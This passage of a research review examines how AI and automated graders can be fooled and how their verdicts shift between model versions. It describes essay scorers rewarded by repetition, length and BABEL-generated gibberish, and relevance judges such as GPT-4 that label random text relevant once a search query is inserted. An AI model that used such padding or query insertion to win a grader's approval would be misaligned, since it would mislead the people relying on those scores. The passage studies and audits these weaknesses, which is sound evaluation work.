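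ETS tested e-rater's weaknesses itself in *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2002), for which specialists in writing, language, testing and software wrote essays that they expected the program to score too high or too low. According to a summary by NCTE, the US National Council of Teachers of English, human readers' scores were within one point of each other 92% of the time, while e-rater's scores were within one point of theirs 65% of the time. E-rater was more likely to score too high than too low. Some essays that received top marks from e-rater and very low marks from people repeated whole paragraphs or used key phrases from the question. The 65% is a poor guide to e-rater's accuracy on ordinary essays, because the specialists were trying to mislead it. ETS later added a check that sends repetitive essays to human raters (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014).

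In 2014, Perelman and three students built the BABEL generator, a program that turns one to three words into a long, meaningless essay. They submitted its essays to an ETS practice service for the GRE, a graduate admissions test. All 38 scored essays received at least 4 out of 6, and 16 received a 6. But 14 of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, and e-rater, ETS's scoring program, also rewarded length, so we can't tell from this experiment how many points came from vocabulary. The vocabulary also consisted mostly of rare words, not the terms a good answer would need.

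*Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) presented a method for flagging such essays in response. Perelman objected that the new version of e-rater still gave many of them high scores. In one collection of 20,000, about three quarters received a score of 5. Test takers who learn what a grader rewards may write to suit it, so a weakness that rarely affects ordinary answers can still matter in an important exam.

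Neural networks replaced many of the hand-picked proxies, but they could still depend on isolated words. In *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism*, Parekh, Singla and colleagues (2020) estimated how much each word contributed to the scores of two neural essay scorers, then rebuilt essays from the most influential words alone. On average, 31% of an essay's words were enough to come within one point of its original score with one scorer, and about 51% with the other. The order of the words made little difference to the score.

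Some of the essay scales in that study ran from 0 to 3 and others from 0 to 60, so a one-point error is large on some and small on others. One scorer also gave more weight to words such as "is" and "was" than to words related to the topic. These scorers took too little account of how words fit together, which is different from rewarding the right keywords.

### Search queries in irrelevant text

Search engines use language models to judge whether a passage answers a query. The query serves as the rubric, and a passage can contain every word in the query without answering it.

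*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and OpenAI, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The models rated 4,222 passages for relevance from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant), using three prompts. Human assessors had labelled 33% of the passages relevant (2 or 3). GPT-4 with the simplest prompt labelled 53% relevant, and the assessors agreed with only 56% of those labels. They agreed with 92% of its "not relevant" labels.

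Many of the wrongly accepted passages contained the query's words. To find out whether the words caused the errors, the researchers created passages whose correct label was 0. For each of 53 queries, they made a passage of 100 random words. They also took real passages that both the assessors and the grader had labelled 0, 50 for each combination of model and prompt. They then inserted either the whole query or each of its words separately, at random positions. Since the correct label was still 0, a grader's average label was also its average error.

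With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 gave the top label to about 14 of the 53 random passages that contained the whole query (26%). Each of these labels is wrong by 3 points, so they alone add 0.78 to the average error. Scattered query words misled GPT-4 less often than the whole query did, and the two longer prompts also reduced its errors.

GPT-4 mislabelled the real passages more often, but mostly with a 1, which the scale defines as a passage that seems related to the query but doesn't answer it. That fairly describes a real passage with the query added, so some of these labels are defensible, whereas a top label on random words is not.

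Most of the nine models made mistakes in these tests, but GPT-4o resisted well, especially when the passages were random. Agreement with people, measured by kappa, only partly predicted resistance. Across the 27 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between kappa and average error was −0.68, which accounts for less than half of the variation in the errors. The simplest prompt produced good agreement with people but was more vulnerable to inserted queries.

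### Answers without the expected words

A grader that relies on keywords should also underrate a correct answer that lacks them. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested for both errors with four small open models: Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They added one sentence to the start of passages that both human assessors and the grader had labelled irrelevant. For the query "do goldfish grow", they used these three versions:

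| Added sentence | Contains the query's words | Answers the query |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that "these orange cyprinids" keep growing throughout their lives | No | Yes |
| A statement that "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping | Yes | No |
| The query itself | Yes | No |

Most models gave the passages with a real answer a 1 or 2, and rarely a 3. Gemma gave similar labels to passages that only listed the query's words, while Qwen mostly gave those a 0. When the researchers added the query itself to the passages, Gemma labelled most of them perfectly relevant. Mistral and Qwen were relatively resistant, so the paper's conclusion that a full query can override a grader's judgement "in most cases" is too broad.

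The low labels for real answers are weaker evidence than they seem. In Alaofi and colleagues' prompts, which use the same four-point scale, a 3 means the passage is dedicated to the query and a 2 means the answer may be hidden among other material. One correct sentence in front of an irrelevant passage fits the definition of a 2, so only labels below 2 are clear errors. The unusual wording may explain some of those. A small model might not know that a goldfish is a cyprinid, a member of the carp family, and a more familiar paraphrase might have received a higher label.

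The difference between Gemma and Qwen is harder to dismiss because both were given the same kind of word list. Gemma treated a list much like an answer, while Qwen mostly didn't. The two more resistant models were also the larger ones, but four models from four developers are too few to separate the effect of size from that of training.

### A competency test that resisted padding

*Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) found much more resistance in a system that scores a test of personal and professional skills. Students read or watch a scenario, such as two friends who clash while leading a group project, and write how they would respond. The system scores the response from 1 to 5 for a competency such as collaboration.

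Walsh and Ivan altered 545 responses from 318 students and scored them again. The effect size in the table is roughly the average change divided by the spread of the scores, so −0.24 means a drop of about a quarter of the spread:

| Change to the response | Average score | Effect size |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 3.11 | |
| Whole response repeated | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Added sentence naming the competency | 3.09 | −0.01 |
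| Added summary of the scenario | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Added stock sentence promising respectful behaviour | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Matched with another question on the same competency | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Matched with a question on a different competency | 1.69 | −1.33 |

In Walsh and Ivan's study, repetition lowered the score, and adding a summary of the scenario made responses 77% longer without changing the average score. In an earlier study they cite, repetition raised the scores another automated system gave by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale.

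The closest test of keywords was to add a sentence naming the competency. Adding a sentence to a response about collaboration to say that the question assessed collaboration did not raise its score. In one example from the paper, a model rewrote a response in very simple English and dropped the word "collaboration", but the score remained 4.6. When the researchers simplified all the responses to about a third-grade reading level, the average score fell by 0.22 points. Those versions were also about a fifth shorter, so they may have lost some content as well as vocabulary.

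The stock sentence had a small but measurable effect. A promise to be respectful and non-judgmental is relevant to some of the scenarios, so part of the gain may be deserved. But the sentence only claims the behaviour and doesn't say what the student would do for the people in the scenario. The spread of the scores also shrank from 1.17 to 1.02, which suggests that weak responses gained more than strong ones.

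Off-topic responses lost fewer points when the new question assessed the same competency as the original one. These responses may have shown real skill in a different situation, but they didn't answer the new question. Only 13.2% of them received the lowest possible score, compared with 35.0% of the responses that the researchers matched with a question about a different competency.

Both researchers work for Acuity Insights, the company that runs the test, and they examined only their own system. An independent replication would make the result more convincing.

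### Why the results differ

The search studies and the competency test don't contradict each other, because they differ in so many ways. A relevance grader decides whether a passage answers a query, and shared words are often a useful clue. The competency system looks for behaviours, such as ways of settling a disagreement, that students can describe in many ways.

The systems also reach their scores differently. Alaofi and colleagues and Yu and colleagues asked one model for a label. Walsh and Ivan's system, built from 26,571 responses with human ratings, uses GPT-5 models to identify features of a response and a regression to turn those features into a score. The regression could give little weight to a superficial feature that didn't help predict the human ratings, a step that a single prompt lacks.

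The starting texts matter too. Alaofi and colleagues and Yu and colleagues started with passages that deserved a 0, so any credit for keywords was visible. Walsh and Ivan added text to genuine responses with an average score of 3.11. Many of those probably already showed the competency, so keywords had less room to raise the score. Walsh and Ivan did not add a list of desirable behaviours to an empty or irrelevant response, which would have been closer to the search experiments.

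Newer models may also be better at this task. Inserted queries affected GPT-4o less than GPT-4, and the competency system used even newer models. But the studies also differ in task, system and added text, so comparing them can't show how much the model contributed. Running a GPT-5 model with a single prompt on Alaofi and colleagues' passages would test this more directly.

### Short answers that depend on meaning

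A grader that relies on keywords should do worse on questions where right and wrong answers can use the same words. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) provides indirect evidence of this. It combines 890 results from studies in which language models scored children's short answers to the same ten questions. Each result is a weighted kappa between the model and human raters.

Models agreed with human raters less on questions that required more interpretation, such as those about reading passages, than on more factual science questions. This held in all seven versions of the statistical analysis. How well human raters agreed with each other on a question did not reliably predict how well the models agreed with them, so the questions that were hard for models to grade were not simply the ones that were hard for humans. Hardy advises readers to consider only the direction of these effects,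 not their size.

He suggests that models may rely too much on misleading word cues. This explanation fits the pattern, but none of the 890 results came from changing the keywords in an answer. Answers to reading questions may also vary more or need closer comparison with a source text, and either could lower agreement.

The result does give a reason for caution about high agreement on factual questions. If students who know the science nearly always use its terms, a grader could match human scores well by looking for the terms. It would misgrade the few students whose vocabulary and understanding don't match, but they would hardly affect the overall kappa.

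### Keyword density and real knowledge

To measure keyword reward in ordinary answers, researchers need a number for how heavily an answer uses the expected terms. Keyword density is the number of terms from the question or rubric per 100 words:

density = 100 × number of terms / number of words

The list of terms about antibiotic resistance has five rubric terms in 25 words, a density of 20 per 100 words. The plain explanation has a density of 0. Counting the question's own terms, such as "antibiotic", as well as the rubric's would raise the density, so researchers should decide which terms to count before they look at the scores.

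Density tends to rise with knowledge, because a student who understands heredity is more likely to use the word. Even a perfect grader will therefore give higher scores to denser answers. The following invented answers all have the same length:

| Answer | Keyword density | Human score | Grader C | Grader D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 40 | 40 | 34 |
| 2 | 4 | 55 | 55 | 53 |
| 3 | 6 | 65 | 65 | 67 |
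| 4 | 8 | 80 | 80 | 86 |

Grader C agrees with the human on every answer, and Grader D doesn't. Yet the correlation between density and score rounds to 1.00 for both, so it can't tell them apart. A regression on the difference between the grader's score and the human score can:

grader's score − human score = a + b × density + c × length

The human score accounts for what the student knows, and controlling for length removes any extra credit for long answers. The coefficient b is therefore the number of points the grader adds, compared with the human, for each additional term per 100 words. For Grader C, every difference is 0, so b is 0. For Grader D, the differences are −6, −2, 2 and 6, so b is 2, and an answer with a density of 8 gains 12 points relative to one of the same length with a density of 2.

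A positive b still doesn't prove that the keywords caused the difference. Grader D may use a wider range of marks than the human. If its scores were all 1.3 times as far from the average of 60 as the human's, the four scores would be 34, 53.5, 66.5 and 86, almost exactly those in the table. Grader D would then score good answers higher than the human did and weak ones lower, regardless of their keywords.

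Researchers can allow for this by moving the human score to the right-hand side of the equation, with its own coefficient, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues did to measure family preference. But a noisy human score captures only part of a student's knowledge, and density, which also reflects knowledge, picks up some of the rest. The regression can then show a keyword effect for a grader that has none. If researchers subtract the human score instead, random errors in it make b less precise but don't bias it.

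Human raters may also reward keywords. Alaofi and colleagues cite evidence that word matching affects people's relevance judgements. The regression measures only how much more the grader rewards keywords than the human does, so if both add 5 points for the same terms, the measured effect is 0.

In Alaofi and colleagues' data on ordinary passages, those that GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained an average of 80% of the query's words, compared with 69% for those it correctly rejected. The words could have caused the errors, but the wrongly accepted passages may also have been closer to the topic, which would make them both harder to judge and more likely to contain the query's words. The experiments with inserted words avoid this problem because they change the vocabulary without adding an answer. Someone auditing a grader can use a similar change as a control.

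Keyword density may also be the wrong measure for some graders. When Alaofi and colleagues lengthened the random passages from 100 to 400 words but still inserted the query once, the query's density fell by three quarters. The errors showed no consistent trend across models, and GPT-4's tended to increase. If a grader only checks whether a term appears, the number of different terms in an answer should predict the grader's errors better than their density does.

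## What changes when the grader's version changes

A bias measurement applies to the specific model tested, which its developer may replace within months. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, counts five versions of Claude Opus that Anthropic released between February and September 2026. The main studies of how grading changes between versions are all preprints from 2026 and may not have been peer reviewed yet.

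### What may have changed

Several kinds of change can have the same effect on the marks. In the simplest case, the developer publishes a new model version, with new weights (the model's parameters) and a new name, and the user decides to switch to it.

When marks fall, someone who sees only the marks could easily mistake a change in the prompt for a new model version. *Who Drifted* (2026) compares the two changes. In one test, a different model graded the texts with the same prompt. In the other, the model stayed the same, but the new prompt reserved the top mark for flawless work and required the lower mark whenever the model was unsure between two.

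The serving system can also change. It includes the hardware and software that run the model, and often a program that adds its own instructions to the user's prompt. When Guo substituted a single line for the instructions that Anthropic's Claude Code adds, the share of papers that Claude Opus 4.6 rated acceptable fell from 82% to 57%, while Opus 5.5 gave every paper the same rating as before.

A model name may be an alias that the provider can point to new weights without telling anyone. Some providers offer dated names to prevent this, but Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, warn that a provider can still alter the serving system behind a dated name. With open-weight models, which anyone can download, researchers can check the files against a digital fingerprint to confirm which weights they used.

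Sunkavalli reached all 12 essay graders through one commercial platform, where some model names were aliases. The study's version comparisons therefore can't separate the effect of new weights from the effect of any changes to the serving system. To check for unannounced changes, Sunkavalli had every grader mark the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of the study. Partway through, Claude Sonnet 4 returned no grades for any of the 12 essays because the provider had restricted access to it, so the study has no results for it on the English essays.

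### Three ways scores can move

Zhang and Yang describe a grader with this formula:

score = g(w·z + b)

Here z is the grader's assessment of a text on each criterion, w is the weight of each criterion, and b is an offset that is the same for every text. The function g turns the total, w·z + b, into the final score. Before rounding, a higher total always gives a higher score.

Suppose a grader assesses research proposals for soundness and novelty. The old version gives each criterion a weight of 0.5, has no offset and reports the total as the score. The last three columns each show a new version in which one part of the formula has changed (all figures are invented):

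| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old score | Offset of −1 | Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 | Nearly flat g |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The new offset lowers every proposal's score by one point and leaves their order unchanged. Adding 1 to the new scores restores the old ones.

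With the new weights, soundness counts for more, so A overtakes B. The average only falls from 5.75 to 5.5, so someone comparing only averages could miss the change. No rule can convert the old scores into the new ones, because A and D both used to score 6, but A now scores 7 and D scores 5.

In the last column, g gives 6 plus a tenth of the difference between the total and 6, rounded to a whole number. All four proposals get a 6, so nobody can recover the differences between them from the scores. Zhang and Yang recommend recalibrating if the offset changes, regrading the texts if the order changes, and not using a version whose scores have bunched together.

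A real upgrade can change all three parts at once, and researchers see only the scores. The formula also assumes that both versions assess each criterion the same way, but a new version may detect faults that the old one missed.

### Three upgrades of open models

Zhang and Yang tested upgrades in three families of open-weight models, and fixed their main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the scores. The texts were research proposals based on submissions to machine-learning conferences, with scores from human reviewers. The table covers 220 proposals for Qwen and Gemma and 300 for Mistral. It gives the change in average score in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. A positive number means the newer version is more lenient. Agreement in order is 1 if both versions rank the proposals identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

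| Upgrade | Change in average score (SD) | Agreement in order | Share of the top 30% that changed | Pairs of proposals with tied scores |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | +0.33 | 0.61 | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | +0.45 | 0.18 | 59% | 86% |

The Qwen upgrade comes closest to shifting every score by the same amount. The new version scored weak, average and strong proposals 0.23 to 0.41 SD higher than the old one did. More than a third of the proposals in the top 30% changed between versions, but much of that was chance. When each version graded the same proposals a second time, its own top group changed by 24% for the old version and 29% for the new one.

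Gemma 4 graded weak proposals more strictly than Gemma 3 did and the rest more leniently, so the average change was small. Zhang and Yang divided the 220 proposals into thirds by the human reviewers' overall scores. Gemma 4 was 0.80 SD stricter than Gemma 3 with the weakest third, 0.20 SD more lenient with the middle third and 0.43 SD more lenient with the strongest. Across all the proposals, the average difference was 0.11 SD, which could be due to chance.

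This reversal does not by itself show that the order of the proposals changed, although Zhang and Yang treat it as a sign that it did. A new version that only used a wider range of marks would also lower the marks of weak proposals and raise those of strong ones, without changing their order. The rankings are better evidence, since the two Gemma versions agreed at 0.51, while two runs of the same version agreed at 0.70 or more.

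Some of Gemma's changes were probably improvements. Gemma 4's scores correlated with the human reviewers' soundness ratings at 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five models. An upgrade can therefore make a grader more accurate even if its new scores can't be compared with its old ones.

Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so its scores no longer distinguish good proposals from bad ones, and its higher average is a poor measure of leniency. The 59% turnover in the top group is also hard to interpret, because at most 7% of the proposals had any other score and the software had to fill most of the top 30% by breaking ties. Picking proposals at random would change about 70% of the group. Another analysis in the same paper implies a turnover of about 34% for Mistral and 52% for Gemma, so the percentages depend heavily on how they are calculated. The old Mistral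 version was unreliable too, with an agreement of only 0.34 between two runs.

The new Mistral version could still tell the proposals apart, but it failed when it had to turn its assessment into a score. It wrote a specific justification for each proposal. When Zhang and Yang asked it to list defects without giving a score, it listed an average of 8.75 for flawed proposals and 8.0 for sound ones, whereas the old version had listed more defects for the sound proposals.

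That failure also depended on the prompt and the task. On a smaller set of 48 proposals, the grader gave its most common score 90% of the time with the original prompt and 65% of the time after Zhang and Yang reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. When the same version graded code, it gave its most common score only 31% of the time and separated correct programs from faulty ones nearly as well as its predecessor.

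Upgrading within one family may still be safer than moving to another developer's model. On the same proposals, the median rank agreement between pairs of graders from different families was 0.30. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han, 2026), five graders from three developers ranked nine AI systems, and their agreement with the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89.

### Whether the newer version simply knows more

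A newer model has usually seen more recent research, so it might score a proposal differently because it knows more about the topic. If so, giving both versions the same facts should bring their scores closer together.

Zhang and Yang tested this with Qwen and Gemma. A separate model extracted about six plain facts from each proposal, such as the method and datasets the proposal planned to use. As a control, the graders also received irrelevant facts, which were true of the research field but said nothing about the proposal. The table shows the gap between the old and new versions' average scores, regardless of direction:

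| What both versions received | Gap for Qwen (SD) | Gap for Gemma (SD) |
|---|---:|---:|
| The rubric only | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| The rubric and facts about the proposal | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| The rubric and irrelevant facts | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The irrelevant facts narrowed the gap at least as much as the relevant ones, so the content of the facts can't explain the effect. The extra block of text in the prompt is a more likely cause. On average, the relevant facts closed only 0.06 SD of the gap, and the data rule out an effect of more than about 0.14 SD.

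The test covers only simple knowledge. The facts included no judgements of quality and, by a rough count of shared words, touched on only 5% of the weaknesses human reviewers had found. A new version might still recognise a flawed proof that the old one accepts, and a list of datasets would not remove that difference. Zhang and Yang also gave the graders short lists of defects based on the human reviews. These narrowed the gap for Qwen, but a planned repeat with Mistral found no clear effect.

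### Essay marks that move while correlations stay put

Version shifts are easier to judge on essays, which are marked on a fixed scale, often with a pass mark. Sunkavalli's 2,377 essays were 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 1,400 English school essays. The 219-point spread in severity comes from the Portuguese essays, which are scored out of 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored them 30 points above the human marks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below.

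All 12 graders still correlated with the human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56, so a school that chose a grader by correlation would have missed most of this difference.

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Portuguese essays. A positive change means that the newer version gave higher marks:

| Upgrade | Change in average mark | Correlation with human marks | Weighted kappa |
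|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. The largest, 133 points, was about three quarters of the standard deviation of the human marks. If a school graded last year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and this year's with Sonnet 4.6, students who wrote as well as last year's would appear to write much worse.

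Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", in which an upgrade changes a grader's severity but not its agreement with people. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, changed in four of the five upgrades, so Sunkavalli counts the prediction as refuted.

That conclusion depends on the choice of measure, because severity affects weighted kappa. In the Llama upgrade, the older model marked 30 points above the human level and the newer one 40 points below it. The two were about equally far from the human marks and had about the same kappa. No upgrade changed the correlations by more than 0.03, so anyone monitoring a grader by correlation alone would have barely noticed these shifts.

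### Conference papers accepted by one version and rejected by the next

Severity matters most when a score leads to a yes-or-no decision. Guo had 20 commercial models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, before the conference announced its decisions, so the models couldn't have learned the outcomes in training. They rated each paper from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance), and Guo counted a 3 or 4 as acceptance.

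Guo's main test, which was registered in advance, used a random sample of papers. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 62% of 183 papers, and Opus 5.5 accepted 10%, a drop of 52 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 68% of 60 papers, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen accepted 15%, a drop of 53 points. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance in either comparison. The Gemini models differ in product name as well as version number, so the Gemini drop may partly reflect a change in the type of model.

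The change in judgement was smaller than it looks from these numbers. In a smaller sample of 24 papers, the models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, so nearly every reversal was a one-point change. A drop of 52 percentage points therefore corresponds to about half a point in the average rating. But if a conference sets its threshold between 2 and 3, that drop changes the outcome for about half the papers.

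A clearer instruction didn't help. When Guo told the models that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions and asked them to rate accordingly, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the smaller sample and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

#### Similar rankings, different thresholds

Guo also asked each model to place every paper on a percentile scale from 0 (the weakest submission) to 100 (the strongest). On 57 further papers, the percentiles from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had a rank correlation of 0.73, but Opus 4.6 accepted 58% of the papers and Opus 5.5 only 14%. The two versions largely agreed on which papers were better, but Opus 5.5 had a higher standard for acceptance.

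The order of the papers did change somewhat. On the smaller sample, two runs of the same Opus version correlated at 0.87 or 0.94. Other upgrades preserved the order less well. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna had the same acceptance rate, because both rejected every paper they reviewed, but their percentiles correlated at only 0.10. Chance may explain part of that low correlation, since the comparison covered at most 24 papers.

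#### Swapping the critiques

A review has a written critique and a rating, and an upgrade can change either. To separate them, Guo removed the ratings and recommendations from both Opus versions' critiques of the same 57 papers. Each version then rated all the critiques without seeing the papers. The table shows the share of critiques that earned a 3 or 4:

| Author of the critique | Rated by Opus 4.6 | Rated by Opus 5.5 |
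|---|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.6 | 25% | 44% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | 7% |

Replacing the older version's critiques with the newer version's lowers acceptance by 25 points in one column and 37 in the other, an average of 31. Replacing the model that rates the critiques raises acceptance by 19 and 7 points, an average of 13. Together, the two changes lower acceptance by 18 points, from 44 to 26.

The remaining 26 points of the gap between the two versions' acceptance rates come from the step between each version's own critique and its final rating. Opus 4.6 accepted 58% of the papers in its full reviews but 25% when it rated them from its own critiques alone, a difference of 33 points. For Opus 5.5 the figures were 14% and 7%, a difference of 7 points. The older version was much more generous in its full reviews than its critiques seemed to justify.

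With the smaller sample included, the newer critiques lowered acceptance by 35 points for Opus, 51 points for the Gemini pair, and only 4 points for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, whose critiques rarely earned a 3 from either version of the grader.

Tone explains only part of the effect. Another model rewrote all the Opus critiques in neutral language, and those from Opus 5.5 still lowered acceptance by 24 points when a third model rated them. They listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked these weaknesses on 30 papers and judged that the text supported 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6. If that check is reliable, Opus 5.5 found many more real faults. But the checker was also a language model, and a real fault may be too minor to justify rejection.

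Zhang and Yang found a similar pattern in the open models. When a score changed by at least a point, the two Gemma versions had given essentially the same assessment in only 19% of cases, and the two Mistral versions in 16%. The figure for Qwen was 46%. Much of the shift therefore begins in the assessment, before the new version assigns a score, so z in the formula changes too.

Which version grades more strictly can depend on what the graders are shown. For critiques of 22 papers, Opus 5.5's acceptance rate was 17 percentage points higher than Opus 4.6's when both saw only the critiques, but 14 points lower when both also saw the papers.

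### Equal accuracy with different verdicts

A pairwise comparison has no scale, so a grader that becomes stricter with all texts may still pick the same winners. The important measure is accuracy, or how often the grader picks the right winner. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model on three collections of pairs. Accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 percentage points from one release to the next, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

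Model size sometimes made more difference. On one collection of deliberately misleading pairs, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time, and the 4-billion-parameter model was right 61.7% of the time. Further increases in size brought smaller and less regular gains. On another collection, the 32-billion-parameter model was slightly less accurate than the smallest.

The software that reads a grader's replies can also change a result after the grader is upgraded. In an experiment where two graders debated their verdicts, the program counted any first-round verdict it couldn't read as a vote for answer A. With such a rule, a new version that formats its replies differently could seem to choose A more often even if its verdicts were the same.

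A grader's accuracy can stay the same from one version to the next even when many of its verdicts change. If a new version corrects 50 old mistakes and makes 50 new ones, 100 texts get a different result. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) looked for new mistakes of this kind in graders that judge how relevant a passage is to a search query. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched the human labels more often than version 3.1 did, but it got 5.7% of cases wrong that the older version had got right.

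The same upgrade can raise a grader's agreement with human labels under one prompt and lower it under another. Yu and colleagues prompted the grader either to label a passage's relevance directly or to check whether the passage answers a list of questions. When they replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini, exact agreement on one collection fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with the direct prompt but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with the list of questions.

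Agreement can also fall sharply in one version and recover in the next. With the list of questions, Qwen2.5-7B matched 47.9% of the human labels, Qwen3-8B matched 15.2% and Qwen3.5-9B matched 56.4%. Changes this large are unlikely to be due to chance, because agreement varied by less than 0.1 percentage points when the researchers ran each Gemini Flash version three times with random sampling turned off. They traced some of the lost agreement to overly strict readings of the criteria and some to superficial keyword matching, so an upgrade can bring back a weakness that an earlier test had ruled out.

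### Whether newer graders are always harsher

Zhang and Yang designed their study to test a common assumption, that each new grader is stricter than the last. Their results, and those of Sunkavalli and Guo, include upgrades in both directions:

| Texts | Newer version clearly stricter | Newer version clearly more lenient | No clear change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposals | GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6; Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, whose scores bunched together | Gemma 3 to 4 |
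| Portuguese essays | Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6; Opus 4.5 to 4.6; Llama 3.3 to 4 | Sonnet 4 to 4.5; Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | None |
| Conference papers | Six comparisons of consecutive generations | None | Five comparisons of consecutive generations |

The assumption does not always hold. Qwen 3.6 is the clearest counterexample, because Zhang and Yang knew exactly which weights they had compared and the scores still distinguished good proposals from bad ones.

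The evidence suggests that newer commercial models were often stricter than older ones when they assessed research in 2026. All the clear changes Guo found were toward stricter grading. Upgrading from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 also lowered the average score on Zhang and Yang's 220 proposals by 0.73 SD.

But three of Guo's six clear cases compare the same older model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, with different Gemini 4 models, so the six are not independent tests. Strictness also did not rise at every step. Five successive versions of Opus accepted 82%, 46%, 54%, 17% and 12% of the smaller sample of papers. The rise from 46% to 54% and the fall from 17% to 12% are both small enough to be due to chance.

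Whether a new version marks higher or lower can also depend on the texts. Sonnet 4.6 marked the Portuguese essays 13% of the scale lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, but it marked the English essays about 3% of the scale higher, averaged over four sets. The essays differed in language, type and rubric, so it is unclear which of these mattered. Zhang and Yang found that upgrading Qwen made it more lenient with research proposals but had no clear effect on its marks for computer code.

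A stricter grader may be either more accurate or less accurate. Human reviewers gave a 3 or 4 in 31% of their reviews of Guo's smaller sample, so Opus 4.6 was far more lenient than they were and Opus 5.5 was stricter than they were. Among the essay graders, Nova 2 Lite was more lenient than its predecessor and closer to the human marks, at 23 points below them instead of 148. Guo has registered a further test of whether the older and newer versions are equally good at ranking accepted papers above rejected ones. It will use the conference's decisions, which are due on 16 December 2026.

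## Testing and correcting a grader before use

An audit runs a grader on texts whose correct verdicts the auditor already knows. The auditor changes one thing at a time, such as the author or the wording, and checks whether the marks change when they shouldn't. Each result applies to one version of the grader, one prompt and one kind of text, so the auditor should fix and record all three in advance.

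### Reference labels

The auditor can run tests on code and use a program to compare final answers in arithmetic. Essays and advice need human raters. At least two people should label each text independently, without knowing who wrote it. Their disagreements show how many of the grader's apparent errors could be errors in the labels.

The texts used to test a grader should be a random sample of the kind it will grade, with enough from each type of author (the grader's own model, related models, unrelated models and people). The sample also needs plenty of texts that should fail, because the rate of wrongful passes can only be measured on those.

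Using other models as the reference is far cheaper than using people. Yang, Hu and colleagues paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers, and estimated that having three people score each answer would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. But a panel of models can hide a grader's self-preference. Pombal and colleagues measured self-preference on medical criteria against a panel that included a model from every family they tested. GPT-oss-120B's ratio was 1.00, which means no self-preference, and GPT-5's was 1.54. When they left the grader or its family out of the panel, the ratios rose to about 1.3 for GPT-oss-120B and 1.7 for GPT-5.

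Before looking for bias, the auditor should check that the grader can tell a clearly good text from a clearly bad one, because a grader that can't may look fair. In Yang, Hu and colleagues' test with equally good answers, Llama 3.2 3B had a self-preference score of almost exactly zero. It chose its own answer in both orders in only 0.7% of pairs, and the baseline for other models' answers was also 0.7%. Its verdict nearly always depended on the order, so the test had hardly any preference to measure.

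### The same failures by different authors

Several graders should then mark the same texts by several authors. Suppose an exam board counts how often each grader passes answers that human markers failed. Grader A runs on model A, grader B on model B, and grader C on a third model (all figures are invented):

| Author of the failed answers | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model A | 18% | 10% | 8% |
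| Model B | 9% | 12% | 6% |
| Students | 9% | 8% | 6% |

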